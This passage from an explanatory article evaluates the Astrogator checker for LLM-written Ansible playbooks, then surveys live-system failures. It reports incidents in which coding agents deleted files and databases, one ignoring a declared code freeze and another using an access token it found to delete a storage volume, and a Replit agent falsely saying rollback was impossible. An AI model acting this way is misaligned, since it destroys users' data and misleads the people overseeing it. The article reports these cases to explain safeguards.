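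Step 5 compares the changes a playbook makes rather than the state it leaves behind. Otherwise, a playbook that only checks whether a file exists, and stops if it doesn't, would look the same as one that creates the file.

### A search pattern that matches too much

No run would have reported the other mistake, the loose search pattern. One request is to set the environment variable `LC_ALL` permanently to `C`. A faulty task could look like this:

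```yaml
- name: Set LC_ALL
  ansible.builtin.lineinfile:
    path: /etc/environment
    regexp: '^LC_ALL'
    line: 'LC_ALL=C'
```

The pattern lacks the equals sign. If the file defines `LC_ALLOWED` but not `LC_ALL`, Ansible overwrites the `LC_ALLOWED` line and reports an ordinary change. A second run changes nothing, so the task passes an idempotence test. It also passes a test on a fresh machine, because no other variable there has a name starting with `LC_ALL`.

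Astrogator checks starting states that nobody has set up, but it may still miss the mistake because it lets a playbook make more changes than the query requires. The lost line would appear at most in the list of extra changes, where the user would have to notice it, and only if the definition of `lineinfile` keeps track of the line it replaces.

### The test on 1,260 playbooks

Councilman and colleagues collected 21 requests, mostly from popular questions on Stack Overflow and the Ansible Forum. The requests are simple, with reference solutions averaging 1.67 Ansible tasks. Some differ only slightly, such as deleting a directory and deleting only its contents. GPT-4 and five open models (3 to 15 billion parameters) each wrote ten playbooks per request. The researchers ran the playbooks on virtual machines running Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, and counted a playbook as correct if it passed every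 test on every system the request covered.

Only 334 playbooks (26.5%) were correct, and GPT-4 wrote 108 of those. The 926 wrong ones failed in these ways:

- 42 had syntax errors.
- 596 stopped with an error.
- 5 never finished, because they waited for a user to type something.
- 226 ran to the end but failed a test.
- 57 belonged to a request with a made-up download address, so the researchers judged them by hand.

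A repair loop that relies on error messages would have had nothing to work with for the 226, about a quarter of the failures. Astrogator's verdicts were as follows:

| Playbooks | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct | 277 (82.9%) | 57 (17.1%) |
| 926 wrong | 70 (7.6%) | 856 (92.4%) |

The averages hide large differences between requests. Four requests, including creating a directory and deleting one, account for 190 of the 277 correct playbooks that Astrogator accepted. For three other requests, it rejected all 14 correct playbooks. The 92% also includes some easy cases, because Astrogator rejects every playbook that calls a shell command, and 130 playbooks did so even though the prompt prohibited it.

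Of the 57 correct playbooks that Astrogator rejected, 18 used features it doesn't support, half of them shell commands. Most of the other 39 were rejected because the knowledge base gives one answer where several are right. For example, it expects `LC_ALL=C`, so Astrogator rejected playbooks that used the equivalent `LC_ALL="C"`. It also includes only one of the two valid paths to the zsh shell. Councilman and colleagues want to allow several answers, which would also require changing the interpreter. A placeholder there currently stands for any value, and it would have to stand for one of a few acceptable values.

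### The wrong playbooks it accepted

Most of the 70 wrong playbooks that passed came from a few requests:

| Request | Accepted by mistake | What the playbooks did | Error when run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a file to another place on the server | 49 | Copied it from the controller | Only if the controller has no such file |
| Create a directory | 5 | Gave it to a user who doesn't exist | Yes |
| Create a file if it doesn't exist | 4 | Overwrote the file if it did | No |
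| Restart Debian if needed | 3 | Restarted it every time | No |
| Four others | 9 | Various | Varies |

The copying request shows how Astrogator can accept such a mistake. "Copy the file /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt" can mean a copy within the server or a copy from the controller to the server. The researchers meant a copy within the server, and none of the 60 playbooks got it right. Astrogator accepted 49 of them because they create the file in the right place. The file's contents would also be right if the controller and the server had identical copies of the original, which Astrogator can assume.

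In all, 61 of the 70 would have worked under some such assumption. Astrogator lists these assumptions, but the evaluation did not use the list and accepted every playbook that met the query. If users had read the list and rejected all 61 playbooks, about 97% of the accepted playbooks would have been correct, instead of 80%. This is a best case, because users would also have to approve the harmless assumptions in the correct playbooks.

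The overwritten files and needless restarts have a different cause. The query for the file was `if file "/etc/file.txt" not exists then create file`, followed by the file's contents. Most people would take this to mean that an existing file should be left alone, but Astrogator treats overwriting it as a permitted extra action. Councilman and colleagues suggest reading such a query as also forbidding changes when the condition is false.

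If a repair loop acted on Astrogator's verdicts, false alarms would do more harm as models improve, as with SQL. If 90% of a model's playbooks were correct and Astrogator's error rates stayed the same, it would wrongly accept about 8 of 1,000 playbooks and wrongly reject about 154. More than 60% of its rejections would then be false alarms. The error rates could be different for a newer model's mistakes.

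Councilman and colleagues haven't tested such a loop; they leave it to future work to use their system's verdict as feedback. In principle, the verdict could be very good feedback, because the knowledge base contains the name `python3-numpy`, which apt's error message doesn't.

### Can users judge the query?

The method depends on the user noticing when a query is wrong, since a playbook that matches a wrong query is also wrong. The evaluation didn't test whether users do. The researchers wrote all 21 queries by hand, but they expect a language model to write them eventually, which would make the user's check even more important.

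They answer that nothing can replace the user, because plain language has no exact meaning and nobody else knows what the user wanted. A system can still keep the query close to ordinary English and leave specialist knowledge to the knowledge base.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, agrees that only the user can judge a specification, but gives an example of how hard that is. Expert reviewers gave a "strong" rating to a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required only that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates, so an empty result always satisfies it. The query about `/etc/file.txt` has a similar gap, even though the language's designers wrote it.

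Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that checks fail if they keep asking developers for their judgment, because developers who let a model write their code tend to "accept all changes". Livshits doesn't measure this, and an administrator approving a change to a live server may well be more careful. But showing administrators a list of mostly harmless assumptions with every playbook would encourage them to approve changes the same way.

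Shorter questions might help. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different results, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. For the copying request, though, there would have been no differing results to ask about. Councilman and colleagues found that all six models read a request of this kind the same way, as a copy from the controller. Astrogator's list would have shown this assumption because it doesn't depend on the models disagreeing.

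### Coverage and upkeep

Astrogator's query language covers little beyond files, packages and users. Councilman and colleagues think ordinary engineering could fill some of the gaps, such as blocks and handlers. Shell commands are harder to support, because each program would need its own description. They point out that Ansible's own guidelines discourage shell commands where a module can do the job.

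The researchers also couldn't generate the module definitions automatically, because Ansible's documentation explains some rules only in prose, such as which arguments can't be used together, and the modules' source code is too detailed. They say their definition language keeps the work small. A simplified definition of the main behaviour of the `copy` module takes 18 lines, and whoever writes a definition can choose how much detail to include.

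Because Astrogator's model leaves out detail, it can reject playbooks that work. It treats users as separate objects, for example, so it would reject a playbook that adds one by editing `/etc/passwd` directly, though Councilman and colleagues note that this is poor style anyway. A definition can also be wrong, and one faulty playbook passed because `lineinfile` behaved differently from the researchers' reading of its documentation.

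Definitions and specifications also become outdated. IaC-Eval, the Terraform benchmark, applies its rules with Open Policy Agent, a general tool for checking data. Nekrasov and colleagues found that it depended on a particular version of this tool, which its documentation didn't mention, and some checks still failed after they had updated it. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) had to update the same benchmark for current versions of Terraform and its AWS provider.

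### Compared with testing the final state

An alternative is to run the playbook on a test machine and inspect the result, as ExITBench does. Hassan and colleagues wrote almost six tests per task for the benchmark. For each task, they worked out the unstated requirements from the original question and its answers, defined the machine's state before and after the run, picked out the values that could affect the outcome, and wrote the checks. The work required people who knew both Ansible and Python, and most of it must be repeated for each new task.

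Astrogator moves much of that work to the modules and the knowledge base. Once these exist, a new request needs only a sentence or two in the query language. An organisation that generates hundreds of playbooks from the same few modules would probably save effort, but for a single playbook, a test is likely to take less work. Neither group reports how many hours its work took, so the number of playbooks at which Astrogator starts to save effort is unknown.

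Tests can also mislead. Councilman and colleagues point out that a test for numpy that imports it in Python can succeed just because the current directory contains a file called `numpy.py`. A test also covers only the starting states someone thought of, whereas the symbolic interpreter covers all those its model can represent. But tests expose faults that the model leaves out, and the researchers used their own tests to find the 70 wrong playbooks that Astrogator had accepted.

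## Live systems: when a failed command has already changed something

Most of the experiments so far ran in containers or on copies of a database. After a failed attempt, the researchers could throw the container away and start again on a clean machine. On a live system, the next attempt starts from whatever the failed one left behind, and some commands destroy data without failing.

### A correct script with the wrong result

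Suppose that the shop from the SQL examples gives each customer in Oslo 10 in credit and keeps a log. A model writes:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 10 WHERE city = 'Oslo';
INSERT INTO credit_log (note, amount) VALUES ('spring offer', 10);
```

The log has no column `note`, because its name is `reason`. A repair loop then does the following:

1. The first statement adds 10 to the credit of Ada and Chloe. Many database clients commit each statement as soon as it succeeds, so this change is permanent.
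2. The second statement fails, and the database reports the unknown column.
3. The model receives both statements and the message, corrects the name and returns both statements.
4. The loop runs them without an error. Ada and Chloe now have 20 instead of 10.

The corrected script is right and would pass its tests in any benchmark that rebuilds the database for each attempt. It goes wrong here because the first statement isn't idempotent. The error message was accurate, but it didn't show that half of the script had already taken effect.

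Ansible avoids most of this, because its modules skip whatever an earlier run has already done. But a rerun can also skip a step that is still needed. Say the first task changes a web server's configuration and notifies a handler, which restarts the server at the end of the play. If the second task fails, Ansible by default doesn't run the handler. The model fixes the second task and the loop runs the playbook again. The configuration is already correct, so the first task reports no change and doesn't notify the handler. The playbook finishes without an error, but the server keeps running with its old settings.

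Other commands do their damage on the first run and report success:

```bash
for f in *.txt; do mv "$f" ../archive; done
```

If the folder `../archive` doesn't exist, `mv` treats `archive` as a new file name. It renames the first file to `archive`, then replaces it with the second, and so on until only the last file is left. Every `mv` returns 0. If the path ended in a slash (`../archive/`), the first `mv` would fail and the files would stay where they are.

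A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes such a loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent's loop built the new file names with a Bash feature that doesn't work in zsh, the shell on the user's Mac. Every file got the same name, so only one of about 883 images remained. In *Agent Shell*, another report on Cursor's forum, a misplaced backslash in a Windows command meant to delete one temporary folder caused about 210,000 deletions across the drive in 40 seconds.

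### Gemini CLI, July 2025

The best-known case of lost files involves Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates it to 21 July 2025. The user, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager rather than a developer, was trying out AI coding tools. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move that folder's files into a new one, `anuraag_xyz project`.

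WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's account of what followed:

1. The agent replied that it couldn't rename a folder it was inside, and suggested creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
2. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder. According to Gupta, this failed.
3. It carried on as if the folder existed and ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`.
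4. Windows renamed each file to the name of the missing folder, so each one overwrote the one before.
5. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent couldn't find the files either.

Gupta saw that the files had disappeared, but steps 2 and 4 are inferences. In the message Slashdot quotes, the agent wrote only that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". Gupta admitted to knowing almost nothing about the Windows command line and wrote the technical analysis with the help of AI.

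In a Hacker News thread copied on the website frontpage, programmers doubted that the files had been overwritten. One pointed out that `move` stops with an error when told to move several files to a single file name. Another noted that overwriting would have left one file called `anuraag_xyz project` on the desktop, but the listing in Gupta's transcript shows no such file. Some suspected that the agent's sandbox had interfered, because the new folder was outside the project folder. Nobody in the thread established where the files went.

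Whichever explanation is right, listing the new folder between steps 2 and 3, before relying on it, would probably have prevented the loss. WinBuzzer calls this a read-after-write check. In its last message, the agent said its security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If they had also blocked the listing, that would have been a good reason not to move anything there.

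### Replit, July 2025

In the same month, an agent from Replit, a platform for building apps from plain-language descriptions, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. According to SaaStr's post-mortem, the agent's queries returned no results, and it then ran destructive commands. These removed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

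Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only in the conversation, and nothing on the platform enforced it. The app also used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't known.

Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at the empty results. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because a model writes such an answer from the text of the conversation and can give a plausible reason whether or not it is true. But the order of events fits a familiar problem with SQL repair loops, which treat an empty result as an error to fix. On a copy of the database, the same mistake would have required only a rerun. Counting the rows or asking Lemkin would have been safer.

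The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback would undo. Neon, whose database technology Replit uses, had already described checkpoints that save an app's code and data together. SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. Lemkin tried the recovery anyway and got the data back.

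Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would make a code freeze enforceable.

### DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, 2026

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the servers and database of DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post-mortem by the community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, reports the loss of two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

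Grigorev wanted to save money by hosting a second website on the same Amazon network. Claude advised against sharing the network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but he went ahead. He was working on a new laptop, as he explained in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

The new laptop matters because Terraform relies on a state file that records the real resources it manages. Without this file, Terraform plans to create everything again. Once Claude had the file, it ran `terraform destroy` to start over properly, according to the copy of the Tom's Hardware article on 3DTested. The file also covered DataTalks.Club, so the command removed both sites.

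Here the feedback was explicit and came before the damage. `terraform destroy` lists every resource it will delete and normally waits for someone to type "yes". But Grigorev had let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` without reading the plan, according to a quote in dsr12's Hacker News thread. Grigorev teaches Terraform, so the plan didn't go unread for lack of knowledge.

Amazon's support staff restored the database in about 24 hours. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, had not replied to Fortune's request for comment when the article was published (Fortune, 2026). Users can set Claude Code to ask for permission before certain actions, though some prefer to let it work alone to save time (Fortune, 2026).

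PocketOS, whose software runs car rental companies, lost its live database after a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit an ordinary error message, a mismatch in login credentials, during a routine task. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent searched local files, found an access token for the hosting company Railway and used it to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the call needed no confirmation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that Crane's team hadn't realised the token allowed this, and notes that some details come from the agent's own account.

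The credential error was the only feedback the agent got before the deletion, which succeeded. With a read-only token, the deletion would have failed with a second, harmless error.

These incidents don't show how often such losses happen, since people rarely write about the runs that went well.

### Previews

Ansible's check mode can reveal some silent errors before they do harm. In the example where a loose search pattern overwrites the `LC_ALLOWED` line, running `ansible-playbook --check --diff` against the real server would show the old line being removed.

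Check mode doesn't run shell commands, however, so it can't predict what they would do. It can also report errors in correct playbooks. If one task installs a package and the next starts its service, the second may fail because check mode hasn't installed the package. A repair loop that treats this failure as a real error will try to fix working code.

`terraform plan` gives a fuller preview, although some errors appear only at apply. Its main weakness is that somebody has to read it. A short program could do part of this, such as refusing any plan that deletes a database, because Terraform can export a saved plan in machine-readable form with the action for each resource. Terraform can also apply exactly the saved plan, and it rejects the plan if the state has changed since the plan was made.

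Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes it refuse a plan that would delete a particular resource, but an agent that can edit the configuration can also remove the setting. Limits in the cloud account are harder for an agent to remove. After the accident, Grigorev added deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's permissions, and moved the state file to Amazon's storage, where changing laptops doesn't affect it.

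### Transactions

A transaction groups several database statements so that either all of them take effect or none do. It solves the problem with the shop's credit:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 10 WHERE city = 'Oslo';
INSERT INTO credit_log (reason, amount) VALUES ('spring offer', 10);
COMMIT;
```

With the wrong column name, the second statement fails and the loop sends `ROLLBACK`, which cancels the first. The next attempt starts from the original credit. A loop can also check the number of changed rows before it commits. If a `DELETE` that should remove one customer affects 4,000 rows, the loop can still cancel it.

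A transaction doesn't help if the wrong statement raises no error and nobody checks the row count. MySQL also commits automatically when it drops a table, whereas PostgreSQL can roll back the drop within a transaction. Transactions don't cover commands that act outside the database, such as the call that deleted PocketOS's volume.

Some database tools now leave out dangerous commands. Prisma, which makes a tool for changing schemas, mentions a case in which a coding agent responded to a schema warning by dropping 87 tables. Version 8 of its tool has no reset command and verifies each step of a schema change. An agent with full access to the database could still write the `DROP TABLE` statements itself.

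### Copies and confirmation

The simplest protection is to let the agent work on a copy. Replit now gives every published app its own live database, separate from the one used in development. But a copy lacks some of the live system's data and peculiarities, and someone eventually has to make the change on the original. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that a sandbox limited to the project folder wouldn't have protected Gupta's lost files, because they were inside that folder.

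A person can confirm each risky command instead. Gupta, who didn't know the Windows command line, could hardly have judged whether `move` was safe. Grigorev could easily have judged the plan but didn't look at it. Livshits's point about developers who accept every change applies here too, so asking for confirmation only before deletions, and showing what would be removed, would probably help more.

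### Backups

Backups work even when nobody notices the mistake in time, provided that the same command can't delete them:

| Incident | Where the copies were | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Checkpoints on the platform | Lemkin restored the data |
| DataTalks.Club | Automated snapshots, which disappeared with the database | Amazon restored the data in about 24 hours |
| PocketOS | On the deleted volume | The company got its data back after a 30-hour outage |

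The last two companies each depended on their provider to find data they could no longer reach. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* stresses that Railway's design let one call delete the data and the backups together. Amazon's database service also deletes automated snapshots along with a database unless the owner chooses to keep them, but it keeps manual ones. Grigorev now regularly tests whether a backup can be restored.

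According to Replit's documentation, users can restore a live database to any second within a window of seven days by default. Doing so discards everything customers have entered since that moment, and the user can't return to the later state afterwards. The checkpoint rollback that covers an agent's work never touches the live database, so a user who relies on it after a mistake in that database will get the old code back with the damaged data.

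An undo button can also fail. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that Undo had no effect and showed no error. The reply on Google's forum was that the problem couldn't be reproduced.

### NaSh: a shell that can undo

Database transactions have no real equivalent in the shell. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, propose one. They describe work in a shell as a cycle of developing a command, running it, inspecting the result and, if it is wrong, reverting. Language models make the first step easier and the last two harder, because users know less about what the command did. NaSh is a design, without measurements of its speed or of how often users would catch mistakes with it. It works like this:

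1. The model writes a script, which the user can read and run again.
2. NaSh runs the script in a sandbox without access to the network or to other programs, unless the user allows it.
3. The script changes the real files, and the sandbox keeps the old version of each one in a separate layer.
4. NaSh lists every file that the script added, changed or deleted.
5. The user can undo the script, even much later and after running others, or accept it, which discards the old versions.

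Container software does the reverse of step 3, leaving the original files alone and storing the new versions in a layer. Other programs can't see the changes until the user accepts them, and after that the user can't undo them. NaSh's approach lets people keep working with the changed files, and it needs only extra disk space.

If Gupta's explanation is right, NaSh would have kept every file that a later move replaced, and the list would have shown many deletions and one new file. The list could also help with vague requests. If a user asks a model to delete all log files in `/logs`, the model has to guess whether to include subfolders and hidden files, and the list would show what it chose.

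Undoing one step can break a later one. If one script installs a package and the next installs another that depends on it, undoing only the first leaves the second package without its dependency. NaSh could compare version numbers to detect when two scripts have changed the same file, but Gyawali and colleagues expect dependencies like the one between these packages to be much harder to find.

Restoring old versions of local files can't undo changes on someone else's server, so NaSh would ask the user before calling an outside service. To avoid a long series of questions, it would first run everything that doesn't depend on those calls, then ask about all the calls at once. In one data analysis script, this would replace four questions with one.

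Gyawali and colleagues also suggest that services offer an undo function for each call, with a stated time limit. A cloud provider might be able to reverse an action but not the charge for it. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began delaying deletions, which gives its customers a similar chance to change their minds.
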